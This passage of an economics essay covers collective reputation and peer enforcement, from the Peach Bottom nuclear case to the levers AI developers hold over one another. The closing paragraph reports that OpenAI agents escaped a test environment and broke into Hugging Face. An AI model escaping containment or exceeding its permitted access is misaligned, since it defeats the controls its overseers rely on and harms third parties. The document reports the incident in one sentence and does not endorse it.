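The law merchant's judge and the diamond club both depend on victims coming forward. The models usually assume that an honest person will report a cheat, but Ali and Miller find that reporting is often not in the victim's interest if exclusion is permanent.

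In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol each deal with the other two from time to time. Only the two people who meet see what happens. Each can hide a past meeting from the third person but can't invent one. Partners also choose how much to entrust to each other, which Ali and Miller call the stakes. Higher stakes increase what both gain from cooperating, but they increase the temptation to cheat even more.

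| Stakes | What each earns today if both cooperate | What a cheat earns today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose that all future dealings with one partner are worth as much as one more meeting today. If cheating would lose Bob only Carol as a partner, then at stakes of 1 he earns 1 today and 1 in the future by cooperating, which equals the 2 he would get by cheating. At any higher stakes he would cheat. If cheating would lose him both partners, they can all trust each other with stakes of 2, because cooperating then earns him 2 today and 2 from each partner later. That total of 6 is at least as much as he would get by cheating.

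Suppose Ann cheats Bob, and Bob then meets Carol, who knows nothing about it. If he tells her, they both exclude Ann for good. Each then has only one relationship left to lose, so they can trust each other only with stakes of 1, which is worth 2 to Bob in total. If he says nothing, Carol still trusts him with stakes of 2, and he can earn 6 by cheating her. So Bob hides what Ann did and cheats Carol.

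Once Bob plans never to deal with Ann again, she can no longer punish him. That gives him less reason to treat Carol well, and he would rather Carol didn't know it, even though he has no wish to protect Ann and isn't afraid of her. He will tell the truth only if the stakes were never higher than 1, a level he and Carol could have sustained without Ann. Ali and Miller prove more generally that permanent exclusion, when it depends on voluntary reports, never gives anyone more than they could get if each pair enforced cooperation on its own.

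Forgiveness changes Bob's choice because, if Ann will be readmitted one day, cheating Carol would put his future dealings with Ann at risk. Ali and Miller show that temporary exclusion does strictly better than permanent exclusion if people are patient enough or the community is large enough (their proof covers groups of four or more). In their construction, each offender is readmitted at a separate, random time. If everyone came back at once, a member who cheated now would return with the rest, and the same construction would do no better than pairs policing themselves. They also give a three-person version in which an offender earns her way back by working for a partner who gives nothing in return.

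Rewarding people who report a cheat doesn't generally get around the limit, but publishing the times of meetings does if people can also prove what happened at them. Carol would then know that Bob had met Ann, and would treat his silence about it as a bad sign. If Ann and Bob can prove only that they met, both would rather claim that all went well.

Permanent expulsion has the same hidden drawback in any group whose members deter one another from cheating. If five companies each behave partly because the other four could punish them, expelling one for good leaves each remaining company with only three that could punish it. This result assumes that members deal in separate pairs and that nobody outside a pair sees what happens in it, so an inspector who visited every plant would remove much of the problem.

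An experiment suggests a further reason to keep exclusion short. Solda (2018) reports that a longer exclusion made offenders cooperate more after they returned, but only when the group had not chosen its length. When the group had voted on the length, the gain in cooperation was smaller, and returning sooner limited retaliation. Offenders' later behaviour also depended on what they thought the others had intended.

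### Savings monitors in Karnataka

All these accounts assume that people care what others think of them, and that they value some people's opinions more than others'. Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019), in *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, tested this in 60 villages in Karnataka, India. They already had a map of who knew whom in each village, based on visits, loans, advice and other dealings reported by about 89% of households.

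About 1,300 villagers who wanted to save set themselves a six-month goal and used an account at a bank or post office. Staff visited every saver each fortnight to check the balance and remind them of the goal. Some savers, chosen at random, also had a monitor, another villager whom staff told about the saver's balance every two weeks. Breza and Chandrasekhar assigned monitors at random in half of the villages and let savers pick their own in the other half. Monitors could not control the saver's money or impose a penalty. They received a small payment if their saver reached half the goal and a larger one if the saver reached all of it.

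In the villages with random assignment, having a monitor raised a saver's total savings by about 36%. That total includes cash at home and money in other accounts, so the increase wasn't just money moved from one place to another. About 7% of savers without a monitor reached their goal, and having a monitor roughly doubled that share.

Savings were higher when the monitor had many connections and well-connected friends, and so could spread news further. They were about 14% to 17% higher for each standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in how central the monitor was in this sense. Savings were also about 20% higher with a monitor two steps away from the saver in the network, such as a friend's friend, than with one three steps away. These estimates account for caste, wealth, elite status and the distance between homes, but central people may differ in other ways that the data don't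 capture.

Around 63% of monitors told others about their saver's progress, and 40% of savers heard that their monitor had talked about them. Fifteen months after the experiment ended, villagers were more likely to be right about whether a saver was good at meeting goals if her monitor had been central. Savers' own explanations fit this. In the study's supplement, one said people might save more in front of an important monitor because "they might get more benefits from this person later on".

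In a separate survey, Breza and Chandrasekhar described the experiment to 128 people in eight other villages. Most would rather give a job as a supervisor, an event organizer or a collector of village funds to someone who had saved a lot than to someone who had saved little. This preference was much weaker for manual labour. A good reputation therefore mattered mainly to people who hoped for work that required trust.

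The experiment has limits as evidence about cheats. The savers had volunteered, and people who dislike being watched probably stayed away. The savers were also trying to keep a promise to themselves, and nobody else lost money if they failed. Fifteen months later the estimated effect on savings was about as large as before, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Where savers chose their own monitors, those without one saved about as much as those with one, possibly because everyone was talking about savings. Still, the experiment comes closer than the historical cases to isolating the effect of an audience, because the monitors had nothing else to hold over the savers. An earlier game the researchers ran in the same area suggests that penalties and standing reinforce each other. Players treated each other better when a well-connected villager was watching, and the difference was larger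 when that villager could also fine them.

### When a lost name hurts

Standing deters a breach only if people other than the victim learn of it. They might learn through gossip, a judge's record or a notice on a club's wall, for example, but each of these gets harder as a community grows. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups that can see what each member does, while large groups with little information may have to rely on contagion, in which defection spreads from person to person. A community can also pay someone to keep records, but that person then needs a reason to be honest.

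The offender also has to want something from the people who find out. A supervisor's job gave some villagers in Karnataka a reason to care what others knew about them, but a labourer's reputation for thrift had little effect on whether anyone would hire him. Similarly, a company whose customers never ask about safety will lose little business over a skipped test, however widely its rivals publicise it.

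Losing one's standing also deters cheating only if there is nowhere to start afresh. Milgrom and colleagues point out that merchants could cheat once at a small fair competing with Champagne, then return to Champagne with their good names intact. A cheat at Champagne had no comparable place to go. The Malawian lender's fingerprinting kept borrowers from escaping in a similar way by changing their names, and the diamond club sent notices about defaulters to other cities. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right that Maghribi traders also dealt with outsiders, a disgraced agent may have been able to find work elsewhere, and the coalition's threat would have been weaker than Greif supposed.

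## Peer pressure in nuclear power and chemicals

A merchant who cheated at a fair mostly damaged his own name, but in some industries one company's accident damages the standing of all of them, because outsiders can't tell the companies apart or don't try to. Economists call this shared standing a collective reputation. After an accident at one nuclear plant, people who live near other plants worry too, and regulators may write new rules for every plant.

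A collective reputation resembles joint liability without a contract, since each company is harmed by the others' mistakes. Companies therefore have a reason to discipline a careless rival, but also to keep its carelessness quiet, because they lose when outsiders hear about it.

In the five-plant example, suppose one company's carelessness creates a 1% chance each year of an accident so notorious that each of the other four would lose $5 billion. That is an average loss of $50 million a year for each. If the public found out about the carelessness before any accident, stricter inspections would cost each of the four $100 million a year. Pressing the company in private until it reformed would cost each $10 million.

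The four would most like to reform the company quietly. If they can't, they would rather say nothing than expose it, unless the danger were greater. At a 3% chance of an accident, silence costs each of them $150 million a year, which is more than exposure would cost. This calculation leaves out the harm to people who live near the plant.

Companies in this position would want someone to inspect them all closely and keep the results private. American nuclear utilities set up an organisation that does roughly that.

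### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

U.S. nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. One company had run that plant, but the accident threatened the future of every utility in the industry. The title of Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

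INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that often include people from other utilities. The team presents its findings to the plant's managers and senior executives at an exit meeting, and INPO rates the plant on a scale where 5 is the worst. According to Rees, INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives in private meetings. A chief executive whose plant did badly has to face other people who run nuclear plants and understand what the rating means.

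INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant, but if a chief executive ignores its advice, it can take the matter to the company's board, which can dismiss him. This eases the second-order free-rider problem, because no utility has to accuse another. INPO's president criticises members on behalf of all of them, as part of his job.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Most of the detail about what went wrong there comes from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors (Austin 1988). Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given plenty of warning, but he attached supporting documents, and Austin accepted in his covering letter that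 the plant had a record of problems and that the company's response had been inadequate.

The warnings began in December 1984, when an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining. It reported that managers were unwilling to confront staff who performed poorly, partly because they expected someone higher up to overrule them. INPO inspected again a year later, sooner than usual. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO put the plant in category 5. Senior managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so Pate sent Everett a special letter. In April 1986, Pate met Everett and the company's chief operating officer privately in Philadelphia after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods. He was concerned that they had not learned from similar mistakes at other plants.

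The NRC was reaching similar conclusions. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for operator errors, and in its own assessment it criticised management as defensive. The NRC's chairman met Everett privately that November. INPO's October inspection had found improvement in some areas, and the plant moved up to category 4.

In late 1986, the company hired six General Electric engineers to work on the control-room shifts and help make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing, but that didn't fix the problem, so they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant down. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, later said at a commission meeting that investigators had found pervasive inattentiveness among operators on watch, which management had failed to correct.

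The company's own investigators heard worse from witnesses, who said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and had fights with rubber bands and paper balls. INPO had inspected Peach Bottom about six times by the time of the shutdown, but inspections that everyone knows about are a poor way to catch people sleeping. It had found a badly run plant, but Pate's letter suggests that it didn't know how badly the operators were behaving.

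After the shutdown, Everett asked INPO to set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. Philadelphia Electric's senior managers blamed the plant, while the panel and INPO blamed head office. The managers argued that head office was sound because Limerick, the company's newer nuclear plant, was running well. Pate thought Limerick was the exception and did well because of the people the company had sent there.

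Pate briefed a committee of the board on 28 August 1987. He said the recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and any improvements probably wouldn't last. Two weeks later, the chief operating officer met Pate to rebut this, saying an outside consultant had found that the problems were unique to the plant. The next day, the head of the consulting firm told Pate that the problems came from head office, and that he had told the company so weeks earlier. Three days after that, the company's managers told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant, but the commissioners didn't accept this.

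INPO inspected again that September and returned the plant to category 5. The company announced a reorganisation in October. When INPO's team presented its criticisms at the end of the month, Everett asked, in effect, why they were raising these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December, the company denied INPO access to its internal investigation. Pate phoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. The company then let one INPO manager read the material, which was about seven inches of paper with no written analysis or conclusions.

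Pate then wrote to the board committee on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, but put most of the blame on head office. Operators and plant managers had lost their positions, he noted, but nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He recommended bringing in enough outsiders to change how the company worked, since moving the same managers around wouldn't change it. He asked that the letter go to every director, the plant's co-owners, senior NRC officials and the company's insurer.

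Austin and Everett both left the company before the plant restarted. Zech (1988) wrote that the NRC would not authorise a restart until it was satisfied that the public was adequately protected. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) set out penalties for the company and for the people who had worked on the shifts. The NRC then fined both, and the company's fine was the largest ever for a utility licensee, according to the NRC (1988).

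### What the nuclear insurer requires

The insurer was Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities it insures. It covers damage to the plants and the cost of making them safe after an accident. According to the ratings agency AM Best, it underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. A separate arrangement, created by statute, covers harm to the public. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, within total coverage of more than $16 billion.

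NEIL required Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send NEIL a copy of every inspection report. The company gave the instruction in November 1984, a month before the first inspection in Pate's chronology, so NEIL was entitled to every bad report on Peach Bottom for more than two years before the shutdown. Pate doesn't mention NEIL doing anything about them.

The 2014 NEIL policy for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, shows what NEIL can do, though the terms in 1987 may have been different. Clark (2015) sent the policy to the NRC in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*.

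| What happens | What follows under the 2014 policy |
|---|---|
| The member breaks a mandatory safety standard set by NEIL | NEIL can raise its premium or deductible, or suspend cover for the property concerned |
| The member won't fix a dangerous condition, or take the property out of service, when NEIL asks | NEIL can immediately suspend cover for that property or for damage a repair would have avoided |
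| The NRC suspends the plant's licence or orders a reactor to shut | NEIL can immediately suspend some or all of the cover |
| INPO suspends or cancels its membership, and nobody tells NEIL within five business days | The policy ends automatically |
| NEIL's board decides to end the policy | Cover ends after 60 days' notice |

A member that loses its place in INPO doesn't automatically lose its insurance if it promptly tells NEIL, because the clause penalizes concealment. NEIL's board can then decide whether to cancel the policy.

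Losing the policy would be serious. It gave South Texas $1.5 billion of cover per accident for a premium of about $4.8 million a year. NRC rules require utilities to carry property insurance for their reactors, and few other insurers sell it. A utility that NEIL turned away would be close to the worst case in the earlier expulsion example, in which a firm must have cover and nobody sells it. Shipowners need cover too, but they can at least apply to another club.

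If claims are too high, NEIL can ask its members for up to ten times their annual premium, which for South Texas was $47.85 million. It can still demand this from a member whose policy it has cancelled, for accidents in the years the policy covered. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*, NEIL requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral, and at the time it had never asked for the extra money.

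A utility that disagrees with NEIL can take its case to a panel of employees from other member companies. The panel's opinion isn't binding, but a utility that lost in front of its peers might find it awkward to continue the dispute.

These rules link INPO's judgement to the licence, because INPO can withdraw a company's membership, NEIL can then withdraw its insurance, and the NRC requires that insurance. INPO and the NRC also work together in other ways. INPO wrote a section on the industry's safety work for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

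### Standing, insurance or the licence

The NRC's power over the licence appears to have had the most effect at Peach Bottom. INPO criticised the plant for 27 months before the shutdown, and the company responded with an improvement programme in 1985 and a larger one in 1986. It also put Limerick's manager in charge of both plants and reorganised its nuclear management. Operators still slept on shift until the NRC's order shut down the reactors.

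But the shutdown by itself didn't change the people in charge. Nine months later, the same executives were still resisting much of the criticism. INPO told the directors that the problem was head office, while the executives were blaming the plant. Directors who might have trusted their managers now had a contrary judgement from people who knew how to run reactors. Pate's letter would probably have been easier to ignore if the reactors had been running normally.

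The timing supports this reading. In Pate's chronology, INPO took its criticisms to the chief executive and other managers before the shutdown. Pate first briefed the board committee in August 1987, at the committee's request and after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO could perhaps have gone to the board sooner. It may have held back because going over a chief executive's head uses up goodwill, or because the chief executive had convinced INPO that things were improving.

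It's harder to tell how much the insurance mattered. Pate thought the information was relevant to NEIL, and a utility's directors would have understood what it meant to send it there, but he describes no action by NEIL. The threat of losing cover may have influenced the directors without anyone mentioning it.

The Peach Bottom case probably makes peer pressure look weaker than it is. When a bad rating embarrasses a chief executive into fixing his plant, there is no shutdown and little public record, so the cases that became public are the ones where private pressure had failed. Measuring how often it succeeded would require the confidential ratings of many plants over many years.

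Another reason INPO's members could be frank with each other is that American electric utilities generally had local monopolies in the 1980s. Philadelphia Electric's customers couldn't switch to a utility with a better safety record, so Peach Bottom hurt other utilities' reputations without bringing them any business. Utilities therefore had little reason to exaggerate each other's faults, and they risked little by lending their best people to help.

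### Responsible Care

Chemical companies, which also compete with each other, set up a programme with much weaker sanctions. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the public came to distrust the whole industry. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety, pollution and dealing with the public. Members had to commit to the codes, but they assessed themselves, and in practice the association didn't expel those that did badly.

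Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that American chemical plants report to the government, weighted by how harmful each substance is, to compare each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members' plants did not improve faster than non-members', and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

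Responsible Care may still have achieved something. Some non-members may have improved because members did, or because of the same public pressure. Emissions are also only one part of what the codes covered. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants had fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme. Companies may take more care over accidents because accidents harm them directly, whereas the public bears most of the harm from routine pollution.

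Another explanation for King and Lenox's result is that the programme attracted less safe companies. Suppose half the companies in an industry deserve a safety score of 8 out of 10 and the rest deserve a 2. If they all join the same scheme and the public judges every member by the average, each gets a 5. The safer companies would then be better off leaving, if they could prove they were safer some other way. As they leave, the average falls, and membership is worth less to those who remain.

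Lenox and Jennifer Nash looked for this pattern in several trade associations' environmental programmes. Programmes without a real threat of expulsion tended to attract companies that polluted more than their peers. Besides deterring misconduct by members, the threat of expulsion therefore discourages heavy polluters from joining just for the badge.

Responsible Care's association later required its members to obtain certification from outside auditors. In the deterrence condition, auditors raise the probability of detection, p, but not the loss, L, so they will have little effect if a company that fails its audit can try again. Similarly, INPO's inspectors spent years finding faults at Peach Bottom before anyone imposed a loss large enough to matter.

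### Whether AI companies share a reputation

If Trout is right about an "AI Three Mile Island", frontier AI developers are in much the same position as the nuclear utilities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes another way losses could spread. It estimates that a catastrophe causing about $100 billion of direct damage could cut GDP by several trillion dollars if it triggered a slowdown. It adds that insurers would make this worse if they suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If businesses couldn't get insurance for using AI, careful developers would lose customers along with careless ones.

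Some evidence suggests that outsiders treat AI as a single risk. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to their policies, and that about 60% of business leaders say they have deliberately slowed AI adoption because they worry about errors and malfunctions. These reactions affect demand for every developer's products, but they are responses to AI in general, so they don't show how much one developer's accident would cost its rivals.

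Unlike Philadelphia Electric's customers, an AI company's customers can often switch. Suppose three developers each sell $30 billion a year, and after an accident at one of them, customers worth $9 billion move to the other two, split evenly. Each rival gains $4.5 billion. If the accident also makes businesses spend 10% less on AI overall, each rival loses $3 billion, so it is still $1.5 billion better off. In this example, the rivals lose sales overall only if total spending on AI falls by more than 15%.

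Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so customers who left one would probably go mostly to the other two. Rivals could profit from an ordinary accident at one provider, such as a data leak or a costly error by an AI agent. The companies would share losses mainly from disasters that frightened customers away from AI or led governments to restrict all developers. Such disasters could be so rare, or seem so unlikely to executives, that companies have little reason to spend money watching each other today.

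Developers that share a reputation also have a reason to keep quiet about one another's faults. A company that learned of a serious fault in a rival's model might worry that publishing it would bring new rules for everyone, or lead customers to ask about the same fault in its own models. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database for reporting other incidents. Anonymity would make companies more willing to report, and the rest could learn from the reports. But as with Oil Insurance Limited's anonymous comparisons, they wouldn't know which company to press for changes.

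## What rival AI companies can withhold from one another

Even a company that knew which rival was careless would need some way to penalize it. Frontier AI developers don't cover one another's losses, but some sell each other access to models, rent each other computers or own shares in each other, and they all hire each other's staff. A company can withhold most of what it supplies to a rival.

In the expulsion example, a shortcut gained a firm $1 billion and carried a one-in-four chance of punishment, so the punishment had to cost the firm at least $4 billion to deter it. The table applies that standard to a developer that is tempted to release a model before finishing its safety tests. (The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which several developers share safety information.)

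| Lever | Who holds it over whom | Is the loss large enough to deter? | Would the holder use it? | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Developers over coding tools and each other | Seldom, because other models are available | Yes, if the customer is small or a competitor | Three times, over competition and contract terms |
| Computing power | Cloud owners and chip makers over developers | Yes, if replacing it takes months | Yes, if other customers are waiting | No known case |
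| Shares | Investors, such as Google, over the developers they invest in | Unlikely, because others would invest | Doubtful, since the investor shares the loss | No known case |
| Frontier Model Forum membership | Members over one another | No | Doubtful, since an uninformed rival is more dangerous | No known case |
| Cross-testing | OpenAI and Anthropic over each other | Only if customers act on the results | Doubtful, since the other can publish too | Tests in 2025, by agreement |
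| Hiring | Every developer over every other | Yes, if key people leave | Yes, but it would hire them anyway | For commercial reasons |
| Public criticism | Every developer over every other | Only if customers or officials act on it | Yes, because it's cheap | Mostly over commercial matters |

### Cutting off access to models

AI developers charge other companies to use their models through an API, which connects one company's software to another's. Coding tools such as Windsurf and Cursor rely on these connections for much of the AI they offer programmers.

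In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of its Claude models from Windsurf with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). News had just leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also cited a shortage of computing power. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay. Its users could still reach Claude with their own API keys or use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Windsurf offered at a discount.

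Anthropic gave up some sales when it cut off Windsurf's access to its models, but Windsurf competed with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so Anthropic may have won some of those customers back. That made the threat easy to carry out. A cut-off like this does nothing for safety, because Windsurf hadn't broken any rule and could not have kept its access by being more careful.

In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports, citing WIRED, that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and that staff were comparing it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not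 restricted Anthropic's access in return.

The cut-off probably harmed both companies little. OpenAI lost a convenient point of comparison when GPT-5 was already close to release, and Anthropic lost the fees from one customer's testing. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not say whether OpenAI would qualify.

The largest test of this lever began a year later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI developer xAI in February, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

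OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company is pulling its models from Cursor because Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and because Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had trained its own models on output from OpenAI's, a practice called distillation. OpenAI also said it would not give Cursor its future models, and that it had to make sure customers used its forthcoming model, Astra, within its terms.

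Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of the tool's traffic. Suppose Cursor sells $2 billion a year and loses a quarter of the business that runs on OpenAI's models. Its sales would fall by $25 million a year, a loss worth $225 million today with a discount factor of 0.9, or about one-eighteenth of the $4 billion needed. Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, though, and a coding tool without the best new model might lose more users than we would expect from its past traffic.

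Most of the affected users had alternatives. They could use their own OpenAI keys or reach the models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. They could also use Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceX had released together in July. But Cursor had little legal protection. Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

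Anthropic made the cut-off weaker still. Euronext reported that, hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company planned to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Greif's merchants are supposed to have joined boycotts, but Anthropic, which had lost nothing, offered more to the accused company.

### Why OpenAI relented

OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) also reports that the agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

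The threat may not have been credible. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats what the news site TechCrunch offered as guesses. One is that OpenAI wanted revenue before going public, so it had little to gain by abandoning a popular coding tool. SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had cost it $60 billion, and may also have hoped to rent OpenAI computers.

The threat may instead have worked, because OpenAI got the protections it wanted. Its contract allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed hands, so it had to give notice quickly, and the notice may have been meant to start negotiations. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't tell how much SpaceX conceded. Either way, OpenAI had a specific contract, a known breach by its customer's sister company and a date for the penalty, and it still preferred a deal. A company worried about a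 rival's safety tests would usually have none of those advantages.

### Computing power

A developer that lost access to its computers would be in much more trouble. SpaceX rents capacity in its Colossus data centres to companies whose models compete with its own Grok models. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a start-up that builds open-source models, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, and that SpaceX has made similar deals with Anthropic and Google.

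Reflection's payments would total $6.3 billion over 42 months. But after the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so from then on only about $450 million is guaranteed at any time. This gives the owner of the computers strong leverage over the tenant.

Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Clubic. Suppose a developer pays that much for computers that earn it $2 billion a month, and would need six months after the notice period to replace them. If it were cut off, it would lose $0.75 billion a month, or $4.5 billion in total. At a one-in-four chance of punishment, the expected loss is $1.125 billion, which is enough to deter the $1 billion shortcut.

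The supplier's threat is credible only if other customers are waiting. If the computers stood idle for six months, the supplier would give up $7.5 billion in rent, more than the tenant would lose, but it would lose almost nothing if another developer rented them the next day. At least three AI developers have agreed to rent from a competitor, which suggests that demand is strong.

But a company that rents out computers may not be able to tell whether its tenant is careless. It can measure how much electricity the machines use, but that doesn't show whether the tenant skipped a safety test. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues for cloud companies to keep records, verify customers' claims and enforce the rules. The paper finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 possible controls on models in use, but that this readiness depends on the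 cooperation of the company running the model, which a careless tenant with something to hide may not give.

The supplier also needs a reason to care about its customers' safety, and joint liability would give it one. A cloud owner or chip maker that doesn't share the losses earns money from careless and careful customers alike. No supplier is known to have cut off a developer over its safety record, and a joint refusal by several suppliers would raise antitrust questions.

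Suppliers also depend on their customers. Anthropic needs SpaceX's computers, and SpaceX wants Claude in its coding tool, so each can withhold something the other wants. This may help both of them keep to their supply contracts, but, as with Daripa's villagers, it may do little more to deter either from breaking a promise about safety.

### Shares, shared warnings and tests

Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Owning shares in a developer gives the investor a reason to be lenient, because an investor with a 10% stake loses $400 million from a penalty that costs the developer $4 billion. The investor could punish the developer by selling its shares, but the developer would lose little if someone else bought them at a similar price. Refusing to invest more would hurt only a developer that couldn't find other investors.

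Membership of the Frontier Model Forum has some value to a developer, but probably less than $4 billion. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's list of statements dates its information-sharing agreement to 28 March 2025, and its *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, describes the agreement as voluntary. Companies that sign it can share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including those related to chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

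Expelling the most careless member to punish it would make it less safe. Suppose one member finds a way to trick models into giving dangerous advice and warns the others. An expelled company would have to discover the trick for itself, perhaps after a customer had used it. That would harm the public first, and it may also harm the members if outsiders judge all AI companies together. The remaining members would also stop hearing what the expelled company had learned.

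The Forum's best-known joint action targets companies outside it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies are sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that distil their models in violation of their terms. When an American rival, xAI, did something similar to OpenAI, OpenAI raised it in its own dispute with SpaceX, and there is no public sign that the Forum acted.

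Testing a rival's models mainly raises the chance of catching a fault. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. If a developer stopped cooperating, it would lose a second opinion on its own models, though it could hire outside testers instead. Its rival would lose a chance to learn about the developer's safety work.

A company might lose customers if a rival publishes harsh test results about it, so in principle a tester can impose a penalty. But when two companies test each other, each knows that the other has results to publish too, so both have a reason to keep quiet, as Stiglitz's two risky borrowers did. Tests of released models also can't find carelessness inside a company before release.

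### Staff and public criticism

A developer can hurt a rival by hiring its best researchers, without anyone's permission. The rival can respond by paying its staff more, but it might lose months of work if a whole team left. The hiring company pays the salaries but gets the researchers, so it may come out ahead. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, Windsurf's executives and key staff went to Google, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, another maker of coding software.

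Hiring a rival's researchers easily meets the credibility condition, but companies would do it anyway. If they try just as hard to hire from a careful company as from a careless one, carelessness doesn't raise a company's risk of losing staff. Hiring can deter carelessness only if researchers would rather not work for a careless company. In that case, the staff punish the company by leaving, and rivals help by offering them jobs.

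Public criticism takes little effort, and its effect depends on the audience. In its notice to Cursor, OpenAI publicly accused Musk's companies of breaking contracts. Musk replied on X that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, according to International Business Times. Unlike the savers and monitors in Karnataka, two executives who have spent years fighting each other in court have little standing left to lose with each other.

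Criticism might still influence customers or regulators, but they have more reason to believe a claim that someone other than the critic has tested. OpenAI could point to Musk's admission under cross-examination. A company claiming that a rival had skipped a safety test would need evidence that the rival probably wouldn't provide.

### Commerce or safety

In these three cases, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI used model access to punish a company for endangering the public. Anthropic cut off Windsurf because of who might buy it, and cut off OpenAI for using Claude in ways that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid. OpenAI's notice to Cursor came closest to a safety measure, because OpenAI said that advancing AI capabilities gave it a new level of accountability for how people used Astra. But the past conduct OpenAI cited, a broken contract and the copying of its models' output, had hurt OpenAI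 itself.

One explanation is that a supplier can detect breaches of its own terms, for example by noticing unusual traffic from an account, and its contract sets out how it may respond. It has less reason to look for carelessness that would hurt strangers, and usually has no contractual right to respond to it. Developers could change that by writing safety conditions into their supply contracts, as Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited did in its policies for reactor operators. The companies haven't published the protections in the Grok Build agreement, which may include such conditions.

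Developers may also have pressed each other privately over safety. The ratings that embarrassed nuclear executives in front of their peers were confidential too. The public record is therefore better evidence that developers haven't used their strongest penalties over safety than that they have never complained to each other.

### After the break-ins

AI developers had an obvious occasion to discipline a rival in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a test environment escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes this as the most notable of a wave of similar breaches.

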